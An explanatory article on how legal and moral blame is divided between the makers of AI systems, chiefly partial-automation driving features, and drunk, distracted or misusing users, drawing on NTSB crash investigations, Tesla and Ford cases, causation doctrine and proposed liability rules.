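# Dividing blame between an AI system and an impaired or negligent user

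## What it means to divide blame for a harm

Some harms are caused partly by an AI system's error and partly by a user who was drunk, distracted, unwell or using the system for something it was never meant to do. Dividing blame means deciding how much of the responsibility and the cost belongs to the user and how much to the company behind the system. Most of the evidence comes from crashes of partly self-driving cars and from lawsuits over chatbots.

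In an invented case, a man leaves a bar over the legal alcohol limit, joins a motorway and switches on a feature that steers the car and controls its speed. Another car has broken down in his lane. Neither the system nor the man brakes, and the collision kills the woman in the stopped car.

A very similar case occurred in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) estimates the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal threshold of 0.08. She was probably also looking at her phone, and neither she nor the car braked.

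What a driver must do depends on the feature in use. Since 2014, the industry has sorted driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A person using a feature at Levels 0 to 2 is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign on automated vehicles. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and brakes under the driver's constant supervision. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system drives but may prompt the person to take over. Features at Levels 4 and 5 do not require the person to take over. The levels describe features, not whole vehicles (Newly Possible, *Driving Automation Definitions*), and a car with a feature at any level may also have emergency braking. BlueCruise and the system in the invented case are both Level 2.

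Formally, then, the drunk man was driving, but that does not settle much about blame. Stanford CIS's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?* quotes the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who calls this zone the "mushy middle of automation" because the line between human and machine is often unclear there.

### Four questions in one

People who argue over such a crash tend to treat four questions as one: who caused it, who is morally blameworthy, who must pay, and who could best have prevented it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar complaint about the word "responsible" in 1968. His example, which Deborah Johnson reprints in *Responsibility*, was a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. The captain was responsible for his passengers before anything went wrong, because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss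 in the sense that he caused it. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and courts found him responsible in separate criminal and civil proceedings. He always blamed the winter storms, much as an impaired driver today might blame the car's braking system.

Anglo-American lawyers usually divide causation into factual and legal causation. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant test of factual causation in both civil and criminal cases. The drunk man's conduct passes it, since a sober and watchful driver would have stopped. The system's failure also passes, since the woman would have lived if the car had braked. The bar's serving him and the breakdown of her engine pass too. The test separates causes from non-causes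 but doesn't assign percentages. Where two wrongs were each necessary for a harm, courts have commonly held each wrongdoer liable for all of it.

Real investigations rarely give such clear answers. The NTSB calculated that the stopped car in Philadelphia could have been in view for about five seconds at the speed the Ford was travelling, and for nearly eight at the posted limit. Eight seconds would have been enough for an attentive driver. The lower speed would also have made it "more likely" that the Ford's collision systems warned the driver sooner or softened the impact, but that does not mean they would have saved anyone.

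The but-for test can also leave a harm with no cause when two omissions were each enough to produce it. Suppose a rental firm neglects a car's brakes and the driver never presses the pedal. Good brakes alone would not have prevented the harm, and neither would pressing the pedal alone, so neither failure counts as a but-for cause. Courts have mostly imposed no liability in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same problem arises when a car fails to sound an alarm that its driver was too drunk to heed, and it is one reason some researchers prefer formal causal models.

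The second half, proximate cause, is a cause closely enough tied to the harm, usually by foreseeability, for a court to attach liability to it. Lawyers need this limit because virtually every cause of an injury has an earlier cause, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Causation* (2016) observes. There is no crisp definition: judges say that the cause must not be remote, that the route to the harm must not be freakish, or that the actor could have foreseen the harm, and the decided cases show that these tests are not equivalent. For an AI system, the argument is usually about foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that the company should have expected and designed against. For example, a company selling driver assistance should expect some drunk drivers to switch it on.

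A later wrongdoer can nevertheless "break the chain" between an earlier fault and the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later actor must usually have acted intentionally or recklessly, and must also be a responsible agent, which rules out the very young, the insane and the very drunk. Taken literally, this makes it harder for a carmaker to argue that a very drunk driver broke the chain between its own fault and a crash. The drunker the driver, the worse his conduct looks, but the less well he fits the description of a responsible agent.

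On Johnson's account, a person who is morally to blame for a harm was able to understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. In Johnson's example, a woman who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack causes an accident but should not be blamed for it. The man in the invented case meets all three conditions, at least if one looks back to when he chose to drink before driving. Whether anyone at the car company does depends on what they knew and what they could have changed.

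Having to pay for a harm is also separate from being to blame for it. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for what an employee did. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having causally contributed to the harm at all. Punishment is decided separately too. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported at the end of March 2026 that no trial date had been set.

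Prevention raises the question of who should act to avoid future harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in human-AI military teams, lists a version of this question among the senses of responsibility: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" The NTSB exists to answer such questions. Its own regulation bars it from assigning fault, and federal statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond, due to her impairment and distraction, but it addressed its new recommendations to Ford and two federal bodies. One recommendation was that BlueCruise should run only with automatic emergency braking switched on. In an earlier case, a head-on collision in California that killed nine people, the agency had explained that it looks beyond the driver because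 impaired drivers often cannot judge whether they are fit to drive. So the person who most deserves blame may also be the least able to prevent another crash.

### Why the system's share is the maker's

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), by Porter, Ryan and colleagues at the University of York, points out that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they can neither owe legal duties nor be liable for harm. It also argues that they are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. An AI system can still be a cause of harm, as a storm can. But when a court or a newspaper gives "the AI" a share of the blame, that share falls on the maker, the company that designs and supplies the system.

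Often more than one company could be to blame. Porter and colleagues describe AI as an acute case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people shape an outcome that it is very hard to trace it fairly to any one of them. A firm that deploys another company's system, such as a clinic that gives patients a chatbot it didn't make, may bear part of the system's share of the blame. Firms can also face claims for giving a system to someone who shouldn't have been trusted with it. In Daily Journal's *Claim: Drunken driver using autopilot crashed employer's truck*, a lawyer for the family of a man killed in Orange County, California, asks whether the driver's employer, a construction company, knew of his "propensity toward risky behavior" when it provided the vehicle. The article also reports the reply that the driver was not on company business that day.

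### Kinds of lapse and kinds of error

A user's lapse, meaning their own failure of care, can be more or less serious. The mildest kind is carelessness. In San Antonio, a week before the Philadelphia crash, a driver who showed no sign of intoxication hit a stationary Honda while BlueCruise was running. He had been checking the navigation screen for a charging station and looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds, although the car had warned him twice in the half-minute before impact. Deliberate misuse is worse, because the user knows the rules and works around them. The NTSB inferred that the Philadelphia driver had probably held her phone in her line of sight to the road, which kept the distraction alerts from sounding.

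Drink and illness both cause impairment, a loss of the capacity to judge or act safely, and it matters how the user became impaired. A user who chooses to become intoxicated makes that decision while still able to decide. A user who has a stroke at the wheel or a psychotic episode while talking to a chatbot made no such decision, and "lapse" is a harsh word for what happened. The categories can also overlap in one person, as with the Philadelphia driver, who was drunk, distracted and speeding.

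On the system's side, the simplest error is a wrong output, such as a chatbot giving a dangerous dose for a medicine. A system can also miss a hazard, as in the invented case and in Philadelphia, where the sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact. A missing safeguard is a different kind of failure because the system may do everything its designers intended. Ford built its driver monitoring, the camera and software that judge whether the driver is attentive, to detect distraction but not drowsiness or intoxication. A misleading promise in the advertising or the manual causes harm by making users trust a system more than they should.

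The main dispute is often over which label fits. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because sensors at long range can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. In the owner's manual, Ford warned that the system was no substitute for collision avoidance but did not mention this limit. A plaintiff's lawyer could call this behavior a missed hazard, a missing safeguard or a misleading silence. Ford's lawyers could call it a sensible trade-off, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react in conditions like those of the two crashes.

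### Who was hurt

It also matters whether the injured person is the user or a third party. Hans von Ohain, the user in one case, died in Colorado in 2022 when his Tesla left the road and hit a tree. The state patrol reported that he was intoxicated. His widow sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had failed to keep the car on the road and that its marketing was dangerously misleading, according to ABC News' *Tesla's Autopilot caused a fiery crash into a tree*. In a suit like hers, the user's lapse counts directly against the claim because the money would compensate for a loss he helped cause. In many lawsuits over chatbots, the injured person is also the user.

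In February 2021 a Tesla reportedly on Autopilot, with a reportedly drunk driver, crashed into five Texas police officers and their patrol cars during a traffic stop. Loveday (2021), in *Can Police Win A Case Against Tesla If The Driver Was Drunk?*, reported that the officers were suing Tesla for $1 million. They also sued the restaurant that had served the driver, and called the crash "reasonably foreseeable", according to Input's *Cops sue Tesla after a drunk driver hit them while using autopilot*. The officers were not at fault for the driver's drinking. For victims like these, the division of blame between driver and maker determines which of the two pays, and whether the victims collect anything if the driver has no money.

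Third parties can also be at fault. The driver killed in San Antonio probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3, nearly four times the legal limit, and the NTSB thought this might explain why his car was stopped in the middle lane of an interstate.

### Four views on the shares

There are four competing views on how to divide the blame and the cost of a harm. The first assigns both to the user, who was responsible for staying fit and attentive. The second assigns both to the maker, even if the user was drunk or careless. The third is comparative fault, the legal rule that gives each party a percentage of the loss according to its degree of fault. A Miami jury applied this rule in 2025 when it split the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The fourth view would divide the cost according to how much each party's conduct causally contributed to the harm.

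## The case for blaming the user

A lawyer defending the carmaker would say that the drunk man on the motorway had a manual and that the car reminded him he had to stay alert. In the lawyer's account, he accepted that condition in exchange for a more restful drive, chose to drink while he was still fit to choose, and then took the car. When the stopped car came into view, only he could still have prevented the collision, because the engineers had finished their work long before. The system did make an error, but companies sell Level 2 systems on the understanding that they will make errors and that the driver will correct them.

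That understanding is the main reason the view is persuasive. Nayak (2023) reports in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault* that Tesla's website described its driver assistance as "intended for use with a fully attentive driver". A driver who stops paying attention removes the one safeguard the company never offered to provide. Chatbot companies argue similarly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has answered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide partly by pointing to his misuse of the product.

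### Warnings and the last act

Tesla used its warnings to win what seems to have been the first Autopilot case to reach a jury. Justine Hsu's Model S veered into the centre median of a city street in 2019 and injured her face. She sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract. Tesla replied that it had warned her in the manual to stay in control at all times and not to use the automatic steering on city streets, and that her hands were off the wheel. It also said that every time drivers engage Autopilot, it reminds them on the instrument panel that the car is not autonomous (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla’s Autopilot caused a crash*).

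The Los Angeles jury sided with Tesla in April 2023. According to Tam and Ozurovich, two product liability lawyers, the jury found that Autopilot was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect if drivers used it as Tesla intended. That condition helped Tesla because Hsu was driving on a kind of road that the manual ruled out. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, replied that Tesla knew drivers would do this and could easily have blocked Autopilot on such roads.

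Hsu's own testimony may have weakened her case. In a later dispute over costs, Tesla argued that her statements before trial about her understanding of the car had made it clear she would lose. The judge disagreed in *Tentative Ruling* (Rosen, 2023), writing that both sides could reasonably have expected the jury to find that Tesla had knowingly misled her about the car's capabilities. A warning in the manual is a weaker defence if the company's advertising contradicts it.

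A warning counts most against a user when it names the danger and arrives while there is still time to act. The warnings in the San Antonio case came close to this, because the car alerted the driver twice in the last half-minute before the crash to watch the road. Ford's manual helps the defence less, because it did not mention that the system could fail to respond to a stopped car at high speed, and it is hard to say that a driver accepted a risk the company did not describe.

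The claim that the user acted last is simplest when the user overrode the system. In a 2026 crash in Texas, a Tesla ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In the Philadelphia case, nobody braked, so "acted last" can only mean that the driver had the last duty to act, which adds little to the argument from warnings.

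### Tracing blame to a sober choice

The drunk driver is a problem for anyone who wants to blame the user. On Johnson's account, people are to blame only for behaviour they could understand and control, and a very drunk man may be unable to do either by the time the stopped car appears. Philosophers who want to blame him anyway usually turn to tracing, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On this view, a person can be responsible for something they did without control if they lost control because of an earlier act they did control, and if they ought to have known then what it might lead to.

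Suppose the man orders his third drink at nine o'clock. He can still weigh reasons, and he knows that his car is outside and what alcohol does to drivers. At midnight he can't react in time. Under tracing, he is to blame for this because of his choice at nine, so his incapacity does not excuse him. The woman who had a heart attack at the wheel made no such choice, unless perhaps a doctor had already told her to stop driving.

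Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have foreseen the later harm when they made the earlier choice. In one of his examples, a teenager named Jeff decides to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some of his staff in a rude and insensitive way. Most people would blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that it was enough that he could foresee treating people badly at some point.

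That reply works for the man in the bar, who knew that drunk drivers kill people even though he could not have known that a particular car would break down in a particular lane. It works less well for other lapses. A driver who has gradually stopped watching the road after months of uneventful trips may never have decided to be inattentive. Someone who first used a chatbot for homework and later confided in it during a breakdown could have foreseen even less. The reply is also harder to apply to a man who orders a third drink because he believes the car will get him home, since what he ought to have known depends partly on what the company led him to believe.

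Tracing doesn't show that the user alone is to blame, either. If we can trace blame from midnight back to nine o'clock, we can also trace it back to the designers who built a driver monitor that doesn't check for signs of drunkenness.

### Two suits in which Tesla said Autopilot was not to blame

Molander and Von Ohain are the obvious test cases for the view, because both drivers had been drinking. But in both cases Tesla mainly argued that Autopilot had not caused the crash.

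In 2019 Micah Lee's Model 3 left a freeway in Southern California, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, were seriously injured. They asked for $400 million. Their lawyer told the jury that Autopilot had sent an excessive steering command and that no driver could have made the car swerve like that. Tesla's lawyer answered that the wheel could have turned so far and so fast only if someone in the car had turned it. Tesla also said there was no evidence that Lee had switched Autopilot on, and it played a video of Molander recalling that Lee had had a drink with dinner.

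The jury found for Tesla on October 31, 2023, by nine votes to three, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla wins defense verdict in nation’s 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial* (2023). California requires at least nine of twelve jurors to agree on a civil verdict. The jurors only had to decide whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, according to CarSifu's *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash*. The court did not ask them to weigh Lee's drinking against a system error. Nor did they consider whether Autopilot's design leads drivers to misuse it, as plaintiffs have claimed in other suits.

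The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Nora Bass, Hans von Ohain's widow, filed her suit in a Colorado state court on May 3, 2024. According to Law Commentary, she had struggled to find a lawyer because her husband was drunk when he crashed. She did not dispute that he had been drinking, but complained that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed the car could drive itself, and that the couple "were sold a false sense of security".

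Tesla has since used the car's data against the claim. Von Ohain crashed after nearly six hours of golf and drinking, with a blood alcohol level of 0.264, more than three times the legal limit. In September 2025 Tesla gained access to the chip in the car's event data recorder. According to *Hans Von Ohain Killed in Crash By Driving Drunk, Argues Tesla*, it showed a speed of 88 mph, 48 mph over the speed limit, and showed that Autopilot had gone from "Active" to "Off" ten minutes before impact. Tesla told the court that the widow's lawyers had confirmed they were no longer pursuing a claim that Autopilot was defective. *Tesla Says Drunk Driving, Not Autopilot, Caused Fatal Crash* (Curley, 2026) reported in March that the company had asked the federal court now hearing the case to throw it out. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

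If the data are right, there is little blame to divide, because the feature had been off for ten minutes when the car hit the tree. So Tesla's record in these cases supports the view less than it seems to. No court in either case accepted that the maker is not liable for a proven system error when the user is drunk. Tesla relied on its warnings again in *Benavides*, as Fortune (2025) reported, and that time the jury assigned the company part of the blame.

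### Deterrence and the price of carelessness

There is also an economic argument for blaming the user. If the maker pays whenever its system is involved in a crash, users have less reason to take care. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars, and drunk users of its driver assistance cause $50 million of harm over the life of those cars. If the company must pay for all of it, it will need to charge about $500 more per car, and a buyer who never drinks will pay as much of that as one who drives drunk. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises US law, similarly argued in its 1998 restatement of product liability that holding users responsible for proper use keeps careful buyers from subsidising careless ones through higher prices.

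Steven Shavell put the incentive argument in mathematical form in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In his model, each side can lower the risk of an accident at some cost to itself, but has no financial reason to do so if the other side must pay for every accident. This counts against making the maker pay regardless of the user's conduct, but also against making the user pay for everything, since the maker would then have no reason to take care. A rule that charges each side for its own carelessness gives both a reason to be careful.

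A rule about civil damages probably also does little to deter drunk drivers. They already risk death, prison and losing their licence, and if they injure someone else, an insurer may pay much of the bill. The rule might matter more for milder lapses, such as habitually checking a phone while driving.

### How drink-driving law treats automation

Criminal law comes closest to accepting the view, since a drunk person who relies on driver assistance is still driving. California's statutes forbid anyone over the alcohol limit to "drive a vehicle" but don't define the verb, so courts have had to define it. In *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991) the state's supreme court required evidence of "volitional movement", meaning that the person moved the vehicle on purpose. The movement can be slight, and the engine need not be running. A court has also held that a front-seat passenger who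 grabs the wheel can be driving.

The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026) applies this test to automation. Someone in the driver's seat who steers, accelerates or does anything else on purpose to move the car is probably legally driving. It would be much harder to prove this of a passenger in the back of a fully autonomous car who never touches a control.

In 2018 a driver passed out in a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. When he woke, he told the police that he had not been driving drunk because the car was "on autopilot". Assemblymember Gail Pellerin cited the incident when she proposed AB 2502, a bill to settle in statute whether someone in his position is driving. Its final version counted a person as driving if they moved a car using "driver support features" that needed their supervision. It also covered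 features that ask a person to take over, so it applied to Level 3 as well as Level 2. It excluded features that need no supervision and never ask anyone to take over. The Assembly approved the final text by 79 votes to 0 and the Senate by 40 to 0.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026) reproduces his message. He shared the aim but objected that terms such as "driver support features" were undefined. Police and prosecutors might have had to work out what a car's software could do before deciding whether a drunk person had been driving it. He added that the driver in the incident behind the bill had been convicted under existing law.

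A conviction does not show that the maker was blameless, because a criminal court decides whether the driver committed an offence and does not assign a share of the fault to companies that are not on trial. Pellerin blamed both sides. She wanted to remove the drivers' excuse, but said misleading advertising had encouraged them to think it was acceptable to drive drunk with the system on.

### What a warning means for the victim

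A warning can help considerably in dividing blame between a company and the customer who received it. If that customer is the one hurt, the company can say that he knew the terms and broke them. It can't say this to Molander's son, who was eight years old and sitting in someone else's car, or to the woman in Texas, who was at home.

Defenders of this view can fairly reply that the driver did wrong and so owes the victim compensation, and that a company does not become a wrongdoer because the driver has no money. This reply holds if the company took enough care. But a warning to the driver doesn't show that it did, because the company may also owe care to other people on the road, and the driver can't waive their claims by promising to pay attention.

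In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen describes three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, so she must either hit them or swerve onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, even though three lives are at stake against one, because the students created the danger. They do not deserve to die, but it is fairer for the risk to fall on them than on someone who did nothing to cause it. He concludes that designers should, by default, program self-driving cars to put the higher chance of harm on the user rather than on an innocent outsider.

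This ranks the drunk driver behind the victim, as the view requires, but not behind the carmaker, which also chose to create a risk when it sold the feature. The Texas woman's family is suing both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026).

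## The case for blaming the system's maker

A company that sells driver assistance to 100,000 people cannot know which of them will switch it on after drinking, but it can be nearly certain that some will, and its engineers can make such lapses less frequent. Chatbot companies can likewise foresee from their own data that some users will be in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

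The maker can also act on what it knows. One change to Tesla's software could have kept every owner, Justine Hsu included, from using Autopilot on city streets. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that cars should enforce limits like this themselves, because a driver can't judge how worn the lane markings must be before the cameras can't detect them. He adds that blaming people for misuse "will not stop the next crash". When prevention fails, the maker can spread the cost, which may ruin a single driver or victim, over everyone who buys the product.

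### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made an economic version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that the law should often put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can most cheaply reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them.

In the earlier example, drunk users of 100,000 cars cause $50 million of harm. Suppose a monitor that keeps the feature off when it detects a drunk user costs $100 per car, or $10 million in all. If it prevents 60% of the harm, or $30 million, society gains $20 million. Suppose also that 5,000 owners cause all the harm by driving drunk 20 times each, and that a $30 taxi could replace each trip. The taxis would cost $3 million and prevent the whole $50 million.

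So on paper the drunk drivers are by far the cheapest avoiders, and Calabresi's idea does not automatically point to the maker. But making these drivers liable doesn't mean they will take taxis. If the threat of damages persuades only one in ten, the gain is $4.7 million, against $20 million from the monitor. Liability for users would do as much good as the monitor only if about 43% of them responded. That seems unlikely, since the threat of prison has already failed to deter them.

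In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A drunk user is badly placed to do either.

Liability also motivates the company to fit the monitor. If it must pay for the harm, it will do so, because spending $10 million saves it $30 million. If only the users pay, the monitor is mostly an expense that benefits other people. With the monitor fitted, the careful buyer who objected to paying $500 extra would pay about $300 extra ($100 for the monitor and $200 for the remaining harm).

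These arguments don't require the maker to pay for all the harm. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, modelled accidents between human and algorithmic drivers and found that several familiar negligence rules could handle precautions on both sides. Calabresi's test gives a stronger reason to hold the maker liable for leaving out the monitor than for harm that no reasonable design would have prevented.

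### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, blame tends to go to whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled and crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet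 on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The autopilot was considered to be working correctly under its certification as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so a bad handover could only count as the pilots' failure.

Elish found something similar at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. The operators shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the tank they relied on gave them wrong information. The *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

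The pattern appeared on the road in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was apparently looking down. Within days the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later the NTSB's preliminary report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and how Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to a felony (JURIST, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, 2023), and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

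The idea fits a drunk driver less well. Elish's pilots and plant operators were doing their jobs with poor information, whereas the man in the invented case had full control over whether he drove that night. She was also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her cases show that blame can fall too heavily on an operator, but not how much of it a court should move to the company. The idea better fits the San Antonio driver, who looked away for a few seconds while the car steered.

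Carmakers still answer that supervision was the driver's job. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, thinks they are probably wrong about both what the law is and what it should be. She points out that makers have worked hard to win drivers' trust in partial-autonomy features, and that existing product liability law offers a way to share responsibility when that trust is misplaced.

### A negligence rule for computer drivers

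Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have turned the argument into a draft statute. They start from an oddity in the law. Someone hit by a human driver who ran a red light only has to show that the driver was careless, but someone hit by a self-driving car that did the same may have to prove a product defect. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that proving a defect can be expensive and difficult.

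Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a new legal category, the "computer driver". If the software drives negligently, the victim could sue the maker for negligence, as she could sue a human driver. Their later paper, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), sets the standard at the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

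Under that standard, a company can't defend itself by showing that its cars crash less often than the average driver, since the average includes drunk drivers. Widen argues that even a company that had cut accidents by 90% should be held responsible for the remaining accidents in which its car drove as badly as a negligent human. The standard would also weaken Ford's explanation of why its cruise control ignores some stopped cars at high speed, since an attentive human rarely mistakes a bridge for a stopped car.

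To decide who owes the duty of care at any moment, Koopman and Widen replace the industry's numbered levels with four operating modes, which they describe in the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*.

| Mode | What it covers | Who owes the duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Unfinished technology with a trained test driver | The maker |
| Autonomous | A car that needs no human attention | The maker |
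| Conventional | A person steers, perhaps with cruise control or emergency braking | The human driver |
| Supervisory | The car steers for sustained periods, and a person must supervise it or be ready to take over | The maker, until the duty passes to the person |

Supervisory mode covers both Level 2 and Level 3 because Koopman thinks the line between them is arbitrary for consumers and regulators. In practice, a system qualifies if it can keep the car in its lane, even on a curve, while the driver's hands are off the wheel for about five seconds. BlueCruise and Autopilot both qualify, so a person using either would be supervising, whatever the manual calls them.

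According to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, the duty in this mode can return to the person if they ignore the driver monitor's warnings or the car asks them to take over. Either way, the person has ten seconds to regain control before the duty transfers, and a court could not find them even partly at fault during that time. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, adds that in supervisory mode the driver monitoring must be effective, and the person must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should.

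The ten seconds match the handover time in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. Without a handover period, a car could drive towards a cliff, hand back control a tenth of a second before the edge and leave its occupant liable. But Widen and Koopman concede in their JURIST commentary that ten seconds may sometimes be too short, if the car has already put the driver in a position from which no one could recover.

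Widen and Koopman's rules would not necessarily put all the blame on the maker in the two Ford crashes. In San Antonio, the driver's share would depend on whether he had ignored an alert for more than ten seconds. In Philadelphia, the distraction alerts probably never sounded, so no ten-second period would have begun. The driver would still probably count as negligent, because a reasonable supervisor would have seen the stopped car and known to brake. The computer driver would be negligent for the same reason. The rules keep the ordinary defences of contributory negligence and comparative fault, so a jury would then divide the loss.

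Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, warn that the complexity of human-machine driving could become an "overbroad liability shield" that leaves deserving victims without compensation. Under their rules, a maker could not escape liability merely because somebody was in the driver's seat.

### A car that takes drunk people home

Some companies may want to sell highly automated cars, as distinct from cars with driver assistance, because their owners could drink and still get home. *Human Masters/Robot Servants* (Widen and Wolf, 2025) argues that the maker of such a car owes the buyer legal safety as well as safety on the road. If the car kills someone and its owner gets home unhurt but is charged with drunk-driving manslaughter, the company has not delivered what it sold.

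Widen and Marilyn Wolf, an engineering professor at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, therefore treat legal outcomes as part of the design specification. They say managers, marketers, engineers and lawyers should work out together which features would protect an owner-occupant from criminal charges and civil liability in every American state. In some circumstances, a person can be liable without fault merely for owning a car or being able to control it. If a drunk passenger can still grab the wheel, a prosecutor may argue that he was in control. One way to address this would be to lock the wheel and pedals for the journey.

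Keeffe (2023), in *Designated Driver-Less Cars?*, argues that existing Georgia law supports holding intoxicated users of autonomous vehicles liable. Since no design can remove every risk of such liability, Widen and Wolf also want Congress to protect owner-occupants, as the Graves Amendment protects car rental companies from liability for their customers' crashes. Unless another rule made someone else pay, this protection would come at the victim's expense.

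### Britain's statutes

Britain has written parts of this view into law. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people whom a car injures while driving itself, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the maker, but the victim doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled. *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, by Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, contrasts Britain's reliance on insurance with German rules that focus on the vehicle's keeper and driver.

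The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by changing who is responsible for the driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act ties its safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is close to Widen and Koopman's standard. A company must take responsibility for each authorised car. While the self-driving feature is running, a person in the driver's seat who could take control but isn't doing so is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives.

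Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, asked whether a user-in-charge would have to step in unprompted if they saw the car driving dangerously. The Act relies mainly on the car to alert the user when they need to take over. If the car issues a "transition demand", the user's immunity lasts only until the period for taking over ends.

The drunk man would gain little from this. The immunity covers how the car drives, so police could still arrest a drunk user-in-charge for being drunk in charge of a vehicle. It also doesn't apply to Level 2 systems. Britain approved BlueCruise for motorways in 2023, but as driver assistance, so anyone using it there is still the driver.

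The immunity also depends on the rest of the scheme, which is not yet in place. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it requires further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless services from spring 2026. On that timetable, nobody in Britain has yet been a user-in-charge.

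### Paying for other people's recklessness

If makers pay for crashes that drunk users help to cause, they can seem to be insuring recklessness. Marchant (2020) argues that automation should reduce crashes, but that makers' share of liability, and perhaps the total they pay, could still rise. He also expects juries to be particularly harsh on makers of cars that use exotic AI, and to award punitive damages more often.

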